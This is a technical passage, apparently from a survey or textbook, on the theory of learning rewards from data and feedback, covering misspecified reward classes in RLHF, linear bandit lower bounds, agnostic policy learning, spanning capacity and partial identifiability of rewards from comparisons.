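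The important difference is the 2ε term in the bound for scores, which doesn't shrink as prompts are added. Suppose there are 1,000 functions and eight responses per prompt, with F = R = 1, σ² = 0.04, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. Going from 10,000 prompts to a million lowers the bound for differences from 0.023 to 0.0002, but lowers the bound for scores only from 0.066 to 0.040.

An upper bound could simply be too cautious, so Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which fitting scores really does fail. In concrete terms, imagine two questions that are equally common, one easy and one hard, and two styles of answer:

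| Question | Reward of a detailed answer | Reward of a short answer | Share of detailed answers in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.875 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Hard | 0.125 | 0 | 75% |

The detailed answer is better by 0.125 on both questions. But most detailed answers in the data are to the hard question, so their average reward is 0.3125, compared with 0.5625 for short answers. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison of overall averages reverses the comparison within every group.

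The class contains two functions, both of which score an answer by its style alone, regardless of the question. One gives detailed answers 0.125 and short ones 0, which is the right difference but the wrong level. The other gives each style its average in the data. The MSE is 0.281 for the first function and 0.105 for the second, so value regression chooses the second and recommends short answers to both questions. Its regret is 0.125 however much data it has, and with 35 prompts it already makes this mistake at least 95% of the time. Value-difference regression makes no mistake once the data include both styles of answer to the same question, which happens about 96% of the time with seven prompts and two answers each.

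The failure also depends on the reference policy. If that policy had given detailed answers equally often to both questions, the averages would have favored them, and both methods would have chosen correctly.

### When absolute scores are worth keeping

Taking differences between scores removes the prompt-only term but also discards information. If nearly all responses to a prompt are alike in the respect that matters, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, while the scores themselves may still show a pattern across prompts. For classes of weighted sums, Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better.

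They show the tradeoff in simulations with 200 prompts and eight scored responses per prompt. There are two kinds of response, and the reward depends on giving the right kind for the prompt. The reference policy gives the less usual kind only 2% of the time, so about 15% of prompts have both kinds in the data. With no prompt-only term in the reward, fitting scores has lower regret by 0.004. With a prompt-only term half as large as the rest of the reward, fitting differences has lower regret by 0.019, and with one twice as large, by 0.249. If the reference policy never gives the less usual kind, fitting scores has lower regret by at least 0.57 in every setting, because the differences in the data contain no information about which kind to choose.

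A developer who doesn't know which case applies can mix the two objectives and set the weights by testing predicted differences on held-out prompts. In the simulations, the mixture performed nearly as well as the better method whenever the data included both kinds of response. It did worse when one kind was missing, because the held-out data lacked it too.

Lee and colleagues also compared the methods on language model responses. They collected 1,000 prompts and had a small Llama model write 1,000 responses to each. Three existing reward models scored the responses, each serving in turn as the true reward. The researchers trained simple linear scorers on 800 prompts and used them to select responses to the other 200. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave clearly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, regret was 10% to 24% lower. This is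 good evidence that fitting differences helps when there are many responses per prompt, but developers who pay people for scores rarely have 64 for one prompt. Lee and colleagues leave open whether weak realizability holds for language models.

### Errors that no amount of data removes

Taking differences doesn't help if the class is wrong about the responses themselves. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound for this case that applies to every possible learner, including one that chooses policies no function in the class would recommend. For any coverage coefficient C of at least 2, any small enough approximation error ε and any number N of scores that is large enough for the class, there is a problem in which some true reward gives the learner an expected regret of at least

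(1/48) · [√(Cε) + R√(C log₂M / N)].

The second term shrinks as the data grow, but the first doesn't contain N. Pessimism with value regression achieves the same two terms, up to constants, when the number of responses per prompt is bounded.

The proof uses prompts with two responses, a common one and a rare one. Suppose the reference policy gives the rare one 1% of the time, so C is 100. On half of the prompts, every function in the class scores both responses 0.5. The common one is truly worth 0.5, but the rare one is worth 0.6 or 0.4. A separate coin toss for each prompt decides which. On the other half of the prompts, the class contains the truth.

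The class is wrong only about the rare response on the difficult half of the prompts. This response makes up 0.5% of the data, and the class is off by 0.1 on it. The approximation error is just 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.00005, but a learner that has to guess loses 0.1 on half of the difficult prompts, for a regret of 0.025. If the rare response were four times rarer, the class could be off by 0.2 with the same approximation error, and the regret from guessing would double.

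Data help very little, because what the learner finds out about one prompt doesn't carry over to the next. With a million scores, the proof uses 2,150 difficult prompts. The learner sees the rare response about 2.3 times per prompt, each time with a noisy score of 0 or 1. These are far too few scores to reliably distinguish a mean of 0.6 from one of 0.4, and the proof shows that the learner can't avoid an expected regret of 0.0125.

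The number of prompts in this construction grows with the amount of data. If it stayed at 2,150, a hundred million scores would include about 230 for each rare response, and the learner could memorize the answers. The theorem shows that no guarantee based only on C, the approximation error and the size of the class can avoid the first term. It doesn't show that every wrong class causes permanent regret in every problem. A growing number of prompts is the more relevant case for language models, where new prompts keep arriving.

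A stronger assumption about the class would remove the factor C. If a reward model is never wrong by more than 0.05 on any response, its greedy policy has a regret of at most 0.1, whatever the coverage. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Philip Amortila and others on classes whose best member has a small maximum error. Ordinary least squares can still multiply that error when the policy moves away from the data, but a method based on disagreement between candidate functions avoids this. In the construction above, the maximum error of 0.1 indicates how much reward is at stake on a difficult prompt, while the average squared error of 0.00005 does not.

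Developers can rarely verify a maximum error over responses that nobody has scored, so the alternative is to collect new judgements on the responses the policy is starting to produce. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give a method that does this with few questions. It keeps the set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the policy tries something new, the method checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference behaviour, and collects human judgements only if the functions disagree. The number of questions depends on the complexity of the reward class, not on the number of episodes needed to train the policy.

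But Wang and colleagues assume that the class contains the true reward. If every function in the class depends only on speed and price, each gives the same reward to two trains with the same speed and price. The assistant would never ask about those trains, so it would not find out that its client can board only one of them.

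## Learning by trial when the reward class is wrong

A learner that can try responses and see their true rewards does not have to rely on a model fitted to old data. The reward model that scored 999 responses correctly gave the one bad response a score of 1. A learner acting on this model tries the bad response once, sees a reward of 0 and drops it. Trials correct overestimates quickly because the learner tends to try overrated responses. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the learner has no reason to try a response that its model scores low, and it can't try every response.

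The learner relies on its reward class to infer the value of untried responses from those it has tried. Even a slightly wrong class can make this inference impossible.

### One good action among many

The simplest case is the misspecified linear bandit. Each of k actions is described by d known numbers, called features. A linear function predicts an action's reward by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The true rewards are not linear, but with some set of weights the predictions are within ε of the true reward for every action. A learner given these weights would lose at most 2ε by choosing the action with the highest predicted reward, but it has to find good weights by trying actions.

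Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that learning can take exponentially many trials when the reward class is wrong. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to linear bandits.

Suppose one of k actions has a reward of 0.1 and the others have a reward of 0. Without features, the learner can only try the actions in some order until it finds the good one, which takes (k + 1)/2 trials on average. Now give each action a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of any two different vectors is between −0.1 and 0.1. Let the weight vector be 0.1 times the good action's feature vector. The resulting linear function gives the good action 0.1, its true reward, and gives every other action a value between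 −0.01 and 0.01, where the true reward is 0. The rewards are therefore within 0.01 of a linear function.

The same calculation works whichever action is the good one. The features are the same in every case, so they contain no information about which one it is. When the learner tries an action and gets 0, it can rule out only that action.

The number of almost perpendicular vectors that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. With 10,000 features, there is room for at least 268,000 of them in this example. In general, Lattimore and colleagues show that for some features and a large enough number of actions, finding an action within δ of the best takes an average of at least

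(1/2) · exp[((d − 1)/8) · (ε/δ)²]

trials. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound gives these numbers:

| Loss the learner accepts (δ) | Trials needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 134,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 × 10²¹ |

Random feature vectors are enough to make the problem hard, because two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product with magnitude of about 0.01. Du and colleagues conclude that in their construction "almost all feature extractors induce a hard MDP instance", where an MDP is a task with several steps.

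Their own example is such a task. An agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and exactly one of the final states has a reward. With 30 levels of states, the task has 537 million final states. About 17,000 features are enough to approximate the value of every policy to within 0.1 at every step, but the agent still has to search through the final states, even if it knows in advance where every choice leads. Reward-free exploration would not help here, because nobody tells the agent the reward afterwards.

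Prediction is easy in the same example, since a model that predicts 0 for all 268,000 actions has a mean squared error of less than one ten-millionth. Lattimore and colleagues give an average squared error of order d/n + ε² for a linear model fitted to n random samples and tested on the same distribution. The number of features, d, affects only the first term, which shrinks as n grows.

### Accepting a larger loss

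A learner that accepts a loss of about ε√d needs far fewer trials. Lattimore and colleagues' method selects a small set of test actions, tries each one, fits the weights by least squares and chooses the action with the highest fitted reward.

The factor √d comes from errors adding up. Suppose there are d = 100 features, and the learner tests 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. It then estimates the reward of an untried action whose features all equal 0.1 as 0.1 times the sum of the 100 observed rewards. If each observed reward is ε = 0.01 above the linear function, the estimate is too high by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is ε√d. The learner could try this action too, but there may be 2¹⁰⁰ such actions, differing only in the signs of their features.

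A poor set of test actions would make matters worse. A line fitted at the points 0 and 1 and extended to 10 can turn errors of 0.01 into an error of 0.19. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 guarantees a good set for any features. (It is unrelated to their 1952 algorithm, which a seller can use to search for a price.) With the right test actions, the observation errors add up to at most ε√d for every action. Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly less efficient set of about 4d·ln(ln d) + 16 actions, for which the loss is at most

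2ε(1 + √(2d)).

If ε is 0.01, ε√d is 0.1 for 100 features and 1 for 10,000. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 on the loss guarantees nothing. The exact bounds are 0.30 for 100 features, after about 630 trials, and 2.85 for 10,000 features, after about 89,000 trials. For the 4,096 features in the last layer of LLaMA 7B, the exact bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if some linear function of them is within about 0.0005 of the true reward on every possible response.

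More trials don't solve the problem unless the learner can try a large share of all actions. Over n rounds with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues bound the total loss by a constant times

√(dn ln(nk)) + εn√d ln n.

Averaged over the rounds, the first term shrinks toward zero, while the second stays at about ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor. A lower bound shows that with 10,000 features, a million actions and ε = 0.01, there is a problem on which any learner loses an average of at least 0.095 per round over 500,000 rounds. The two bounds agree on how the loss grows, but they are far apart in this example, where the lower bound is only about a tenth of ε√d.

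Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, explain why ε√d matters. When it is large, someone who knows nothing about the reward could have produced equally accurate features, as the example with random vectors shows. When it is small enough, the features must contain information about the reward. A small approximation error is therefore good evidence that the features are informative if there are few of them, but weak evidence if there are thousands.

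These results are for the worst-case features. Lattimore and colleagues also give a measure for a particular set of features and number of trials. It is the largest value a linear function can reach on any action if it stays between −1 and 1 on the test actions. The test actions are chosen to make this value as small as possible. For a straight line over an interval, with tests at both ends, the value is 1, and every estimate is within 3ε of the true reward.

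### When the choices change from round to round

A language model has a different set of possible responses for each prompt, so it can't choose its test actions freely. The usual approach in such cases is optimism, in which the learner adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward and chooses the action with the highest total. This makes it try actions whose rewards are uncertain. The bonus shrinks as data accumulate, because the learner treats every deviation from its model as noise that will average out.

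Lattimore and colleagues show how a small systematic error can make this method fail. Suppose there are two features, with true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. In the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one response available, which alternates between 0.01 of the first feature and 0.01 of the second. The true weights predict rewards of 0.005 and −0.005, but the actual rewards differ from these by 0.01 and are −0.005 and 0.005. The learner therefore infers weights of −0.5 and 0.5, with the signs reversed, and becomes very confident in them.

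In the second half, the learner can choose between a response with features 2 and 1, worth 0.5, and a response with no features, worth 0. It estimates the first at −0.5, so it always chooses the response with no features. That response's reward provides no evidence about the weights, so the learner never corrects its estimate.

The remedy is a second bonus for possible model error, which doesn't average out in the same way. The learner has to know ε to calculate this bonus. If the bonus is correctly sized, the loss per round falls to about ε√d, up to a logarithmic factor. In 2019, Lattimore and colleagues knew of no method that achieved this without knowing ε.

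Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, apply the same idea to a policy with the KL penalty used in RLHF. They assume that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the rewards seen so far, then adds an uncertainty bonus and ζ. It uses the policy that maximizes this raised estimate minus the KL penalty of strength τ.

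Over T rounds, they bound the total regret by a constant times

(1/τ) · [D ln(NT/δ) + Tζ²],

where N is the number of functions in the class and D measures its complexity. The first term grows slowly if D does, so the average regret approaches a multiple of ζ²/τ. For ζ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, ζ²/τ is 0.001.

This number is much better than ε√d, but it uses a different measure of regret, in which Hong and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the value of every policy, including the best one. Consider again the response worth 0.1 among 268,000, and suppose the reference policy gives all of them equally often. With τ = 0.1, the best penalized policy gives the good response only 2.7 times as often as the reference policy does, or about once in 100,000 answers. A learner that never finds this response therefore has almost no regret by this measure, although its reward is 0.1 lower than it could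 be.

With τ = 0.005, the best penalized policy gives the good response 99.9% of the time, so the learner has to find that response. The error term in Hong and colleagues' bound still has no factor for the number of features. This is hard to reconcile with the lower bound for hidden actions, so their result is not good evidence that a KL penalty avoids the factor √d.

The learner also has to know ζ, because leaving it out of the bonus brings back the problem of the reversed weights. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different values of ζ and choosing among them with a model-selection method, which adds to the regret. Their analysis assumes numerical rewards with well-behaved noise and doesn't cover preferences or reward errors that are occasionally very large.

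The complexity D, a version of the eluder dimension, is a further obstacle for neural networks. It measures how often functions that agree on all earlier actions can still disagree on a new one. For linear functions it is roughly d. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, although a different algorithm can learn this class with fewer trials.

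### Comparing policies without a reward class

The learner could also give up modelling the reward. In agnostic policy learning, it has a class Π of policies and tries to come within ε of the best policy in Π, whatever the true reward is. This is a weaker assumption than having a reward class, because any reward class can be turned into a policy class of the same size by taking the greedy policy for each reward function. Li points out that the reverse isn't possible in general.

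For a single step with K actions, the learner can evaluate all the policies with the same data. In each round it picks an action uniformly at random and records the reward r. To estimate the value of a policy π, it averages

K · r if π would have chosen the same action, and 0 otherwise.

The policy agrees with the random choice with probability 1/K, and the factor K makes up for the rounds in which they disagree, so the average is correct in expectation for every policy.

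The cost is a high variance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the square of each term is at most K², but the term is nonzero only with probability 1/K, so the variance is at most K. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, then shows that for small ε all the estimates are within ε/2 of the truth after about

n = (8K/ε²) ln(2|Π|/δ)

rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. As in agnostic prediction, the policy that looks best is then at most ε worse than the best in the class.

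For 1,000 policies, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 85,000 rounds. Choosing among 1,000 prediction rules at the same accuracy took about 2,100 samples, because each labelled example shows whether every one of the rules was right. A trial shows the reward of only one action, so it gives no information about the policies that would have chosen a different one.

The method becomes useless when actions are whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10²³⁵ possible texts of 50 words. A random text almost never matches what any sensible policy would write, so nearly every trial would add a zero to every average.

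Two alternatives avoid the factor K. The learner can run each policy separately, which takes about 2.1 million trials for 1,000 policies but is infeasible for all the settings of a neural network. It can also draw responses from the reference policy and weight them by how much more likely each policy makes them than the reference policy does. The coverage coefficient C then replaces K. About 63,000 trials are enough if no policy in the class makes any response more than 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy does, which is the limit that a KL penalty with τ = 0.5 enforces. But the guarantee then compares the learner only with policies close to the reference policy.

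### Spanning capacity

With A actions at each of H steps, the same method needs on the order of A^H ln|Π|/ε² trials, because a random sequence of actions has to match the policy at every step. For two actions and 20 steps, A^H is about a million. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) ask which policy classes need fewer trials.

Their answer uses a quantity they call the spanning capacity. Suppose every policy in the class is run from the same starting point in a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. At each step, the policies together reach some number of distinct state-action pairs. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic environments.

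In some policy classes, every policy follows the same fixed routine but departs from it in one situation. There can be millions of these policies, one for each situation. But in a deterministic 20-step environment, a policy either never meets its situation or departs at one of the 20 steps. The class can therefore produce at most 21 action sequences, and its spanning capacity is 21. If policies may depart in two situations, there are at most 211 sequences.

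For a single step, the spanning capacity is the largest number of different responses that the policies give to one prompt. It is 10 if the policies only choose among ten drafts, however long the drafts are, and it equals the number of possible texts if the policies can write any text.

The capacity sets a lower bound on the number of trials, for the same reason as in the linear bandit. Someone could place a reward at just one of the combinations that the class can reach. Each trial passes through only one of them at that step, so the learner has to search. Jia and colleagues prove that learning a class with spanning capacity S takes at least about S/ε² trials and, apart from constants, at most

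(HS/ε²) ln(|Π|/δ)

if the learner has a simulator that it can start in any state.

This also shows why a class that contains the best policy can still be hard to learn. Du and colleagues give an example in which the best policy is exactly linear in the features and separates good actions from bad ones by a clear margin, yet the learner needs a number of trials proportional to the smaller of 2^H and 2^d. The linear policies in this example can reach every final state, so their spanning capacity is very large. A learner that could watch an expert follow the best policy could imitate the expert after a moderate number of demonstrations.

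### When the learner cannot go back

Many learners have no simulator and must start every attempt from the beginning. Jia and colleagues prove that a small spanning capacity is then not enough for efficient learning. Their counterexample has a vast number of combination locks, and each attempt begins at a randomly drawn one. On a small share of the locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 50% to 75%. On the rest, the learner's actions don't affect the chance. A simulator would let the learner return to the same lock until it had worked out the sequence, but without one it will almost never see the same lock twice. The number of trials it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity.

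An extra condition called the sunflower property makes learning possible again. It requires a small set of core policies. Every policy in the class must behave like one of them unless it passes through a few special states of its own. The policies that depart from a routine once have this property. Their core consists of one policy that never departs and 20 that each depart at a fixed step regardless of the situation. Data from these 21 policies cover nearly everything the others do, and the learner explores the special states separately if a policy is likely to reach them. Whether the condition is necessary is an open question.

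Li's thesis extends this work to other ways of gathering data. Its results suggest that the kind of access a learner has to the environment can matter as much as the choice of policy class.

| What the learner can do | Result for agnostic policy learning |
| --- | --- |
| Return to any state it has already seen | The number of trials can grow with the spanning capacity even if the actual environment is simple |
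| Ask an expert for the value of any action | Efficient if the expert's policy is in the class; otherwise the number of trials can still grow with the spanning capacity |
| Start from a given, well-spread set of states | No efficient method exists in general |
| Return to seen states and also start from a well-spread set | Efficient if a limited number of hidden states produce everything the learner observes |

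In the first row, an environment is "simple" if a single, well-chosen data distribution would cover everything the policies do. Methods that model the value of actions can take advantage of this if their class contains the true values, but Li proves that agnostic policy learning sometimes cannot. Without a reward class, the learner avoids approximation error but also loses the means of generalizing from one state to another.

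Suppose the expert's policy is outside the class, but the class contains a policy that earns just as much. Jia and colleagues show that the expert's help may still not reduce the number of trials below the spanning capacity. The expert's values are the rewards the learner can expect if it acts optimally from then on, but there may be no policy in the class that does so in every state.

### Why the seller escaped

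The seller who fitted a line to demand also had a wrong model and learned by trial. Revenue under a linear demand curve is β₀p + β₁p², so the seller's problem is a misspecified linear bandit with only two features, p and p². This makes the factor √d small, but that alone doesn't explain the seller's success. For demand 1 − p², true revenue is p − p³, and the closest function of the seller's form is off by up to 0.039. The general bound allows a loss of 0.23, or 60% of the maximum revenue of 0.385, yet the seller's price converges to the true optimum.

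One reason is that prices have an order. A line can match this demand curve to within 0.005 over a range of 0.1 on either side of the current price, and to within 0.0005 over a range of 0.03. The seller reduces the approximation error by refitting the line in a small neighbourhood of the current price and moving that neighbourhood as the price changes. Almost perpendicular actions have no such neighbourhood, because they are all about equally far from one another.

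The other reason is that the seller knows more about the true reward. Revenue has a single peak, so the seller can learn whether to raise or lower the price even by experimenting around a disappointing one. In the linear bandit, the learner knows only that the rewards are within ε of some linear function, so there could be a peak at any action it has not tried.

The hazard-rate condition guarantees that revenue has a single peak. Without it, the seller can face a similar search. In the example with two groups of buyers, sales near the lower peak gave no evidence of the higher one.

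## When feedback cannot tell several rewards apart

The learner with 268,000 actions could find the good one by trying them all, but some uncertainty about the reward remains no matter how much data the learner has. If people would give the same feedback under two different reward functions, even unlimited and perfectly accurate feedback leaves both in the consistent set. This is harmless if one policy is good under both. Otherwise, the learner has to act without knowing which reward is the true one.

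### Changes that feedback does not reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat each kind of feedback as a function f that maps a reward r to data. Unlimited data determine f(r), so the consistent set contains every reward r′ with f(r′) = f(r). For multi-step tasks, they work out which changes to r leave f(r) unchanged.

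One such change is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the current one. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 for a hallway and 0 everywhere else. A delivery robot then earns 5 extra for entering the hallway and loses 5 for leaving it. Any delivery that starts and ends elsewhere has the same total reward as before.

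Another change shifts reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same. If a shortcut is dry half the time and wet half the time, rewards of 1 for dry and 0 for wet average 0.5, and so do rewards of 10 for dry and −9 for wet.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations by an expert who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
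| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors, with costlier errors being rarer | Potential shaping, and shifts between outcomes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of parts of episodes | Nothing that can occur |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | At least the scale of the reward, and in some tasks everything except the order of rewards and which are zero |

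The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen or that the agent can't reach. Comparing parts of episodes reveals potential shaping because a part can end in the hallway, before the robot loses the 5 points it gained earlier.

### Which changes affect the choice of policy

If the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the same environment, most of these changes don't matter. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons without errors are the one notable exception.

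Suppose a customer always prefers delivery within an hour to delivery the same day, and same-day delivery to delivery next week. Delivery within an hour is worth 1 and delivery next week is worth 0. A courier can take a safe road, which guarantees same-day delivery, or a risky road, which is equally likely to lead to delivery within an hour or next week and so is worth 0.5 on average. If same-day delivery is worth 0.9, the safe road is better by 0.4. If it is worth 0.1, the risky road is better by 0.4. The customer ranks individual deliveries the same way in both cases.

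A customer who made Bradley–Terry errors would reveal more. They would choose one-hour over same-day delivery 52% of the time if same-day delivery were worth 0.9, and 71% of the time if it were worth 0.1. But to use these frequencies, the learner needs many repetitions of the same comparison and the correct model of how errors depend on rewards. A more direct solution is to ask the customer to choose between the safe road and the gamble.

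Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. If the shortcut is now dry 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 if the rewards are 1 and 0, but 8.1 if they are 10 and −9. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, the average reward of an action whose outcome probabilities have changed could be anything. Feedback from both environments would resolve the ambiguity here, because only the rewards 1 and 0 average 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

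Varying the environment can therefore matter more than collecting more feedback. In grid tasks with different layouts, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds that the layouts, not the amount of feedback, determine how far the set of consistent rewards can shrink. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the idea to games, where a learner can vary its own behaviour to put the other player in different environments.

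### One model for many prompts

The problem with error-free comparisons can arise for language models even without random outcomes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two models. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. Model B wins two comparisons out of three, although model A is far better overall. They prove that no algorithm that knows only which response is better can always select the best available model. Comparisons would be enough if a single model could give the best answer to every prompt, but the difficulty arises when choosing a model means trading one prompt off against another.

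Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how large the loss can be. They picture a language model as a set of strategies and a rule for assigning prompts to them. The rule is imperfect because the model can't recognize the ideal strategy for each prompt. In the simplest case, it must use one strategy for three questions:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
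| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Careful, if second best is nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Careful, if second best is nearly useless | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The careful strategy comes second on every question in both cases, so the two cases produce the same comparisons. RLHF behaves here like a voting rule that gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each question, so the direct strategy wins with four points to the careful strategy's three. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a model with m strategies and a very large number of prompts, any method based on error-free comparisons can fall short of the best achievable reward by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

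Errors in people's choices don't necessarily help tell rewards apart. In one version of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing a response is its reward divided by the sum of both rewards. Doubling all rewards for one prompt then makes that prompt twice as important without changing any choice probability. The logistic version used so far leaves only the level of reward for each prompt undetermined, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

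Asking people how much better one response is than another can supply this missing information. Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay for an improvement, for over 25,000 pairs of responses. This took about 6% to 10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This is some evidence that the amounts are consistent, but the test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, and nobody had to pay the amounts they stated. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that needs only on the order of (log m)² such numerical judgements to keep the shortfall within a constant factor.

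### The best possible guarantee

When several rewards remain, the learner's best guarantee depends on whether they have a good policy in common. Let C be the consistent set after unlimited feedback. Every reward in C produces the same data, so the learner chooses its policy in the same way whichever reward is true. The best it can do is choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, as with the regional train. That regret is

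min over π of max over r in C of [V*(r) − V(π, r)].

Here V*(r) is the best value any policy achieves under r, and V(π, r) is the value of π under r. No learner can guarantee regret below this minimax regret, and a learner that knows C can achieve it. So a policy can be within ε of optimal under every consistent reward only if the minimax regret is at most ε.

Take three actions and two consistent rewards:

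| Action | First reward | Second reward | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Action c has a regret of 0.2 under either reward. No mixture of actions does better, because its values under the two rewards add up to at most 1.6, so one of them is at most 0.8. Without action c, the two values always add up to 1, so the best guaranteed value is 0.5, which the learner gets by choosing a and b with equal probability.

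Many reward-learning methods pick one reward that fits the data and optimize it. Such a method would never choose c, because c is optimal under neither reward. It would choose a or b and risk a regret of 1.

Without action c, allowing a PAC guarantee to fail with probability δ gets around the limit only if δ is at least 0.5. A learner that tosses a coin and then commits to a or b has no regret half of the time, so it can guarantee zero regret with δ = 0.5. If δ is below 0.5, the outputs that fail under the first reward and those that fail under the second have a combined probability below 1, so some output must succeed under both. No policy has a regret below 0.5 under both rewards, so the learner can't guarantee less than that.

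Lee and colleagues prove their lower bound for fixed data with an approximate version of this argument, using pairs of rewards that produce nearly the same data.

### Measuring the loss from ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues ask whether all consistent rewards lead to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how large the loss can be when they don't. For each use of the reward, they define L(r, x) as the loss from output x if r is the true reward. They recommend the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the consistent set, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for this use. If x is a policy and L is its regret, the uninformativeness is the minimax regret.

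In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the first action is worth 1 under one reward and 1 − Δ under the other, while the second action is worth 0 and 1 respectively. The best action depends on the reward, but the first action never loses more than Δ, so the learner can safely choose it if Δ is 0.1. Mixing the two actions equally would be worse, not better as they suggest, because the mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. Choosing the second action about 9% of the time slightly reduces the worst-case regret, from 0.1 to 0.091.

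Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves a narrower problem than choosing a policy. It estimates how much better one given policy is than another, using three kinds of feedback:

- demonstrations by experts whose regret is at most a known amount
- error-free comparisons of episodes
- error-free comparisons of policies

The difference in value between two fixed policies is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state, action and step. The weights are the differences in how often the policies visit each combination. Rob-ReL estimates these frequencies from recorded episodes. It also uses reward-free exploration to learn the environments in which the experts acted, because it needs the value of an optimal policy there.

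It then searches for the smallest difference m and the largest difference M among rewards consistent with the feedback. In each search, it repeatedly adjusts the reward to lower or raise the difference and increases a penalty on any feedback the reward contradicts. The estimate is the midpoint (m + M)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε. For S states, A actions, H steps and k pieces of feedback, the algorithm needs at most the following, up to constants and logarithms:

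- Recorded episodes of each policy: SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) · ln(1/δ)
- Exploratory episodes in each expert's environment: SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) · (S + ln(1/δ))
- Search iterations: H^(5/2)/(ξε²) · (√(SA) + √H/ξ) · (1 + √(Hk(H/ξ² + SA)))²

Here ξ is a margin by which some reward must satisfy all the feedback. Halving ξ quadruples the bounds on episodes and, when ξ is small, multiplies the bound on iterations by about 16. Requiring this margin also excludes experts known to be exactly optimal, because no reward can satisfy exact optimality by a positive margin. More episodes reduce ε, but only further feedback, such as another comparison, can reduce the uninformativeness.

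In a small experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigned values to three objects on a road. Under her true reward, always steering right was better than always steering left by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.20 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been off by up to 1.64. The guarantee was valid but weak, since the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

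Of these policies, steering right is the safer choice because it risks losing 0.62, while steering left risks losing 1.02. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a similar rule for deciding whom to treat when data only put bounds on an outcome. The decision depends on the midpoint of the bounds.

### When behaviour fits every reward

The guarantees so far assume that the learner knows how people turn their rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into behaviour, biases included. The learner observes the behaviour p(R) perfectly. They prove that for every behaviour and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce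 the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

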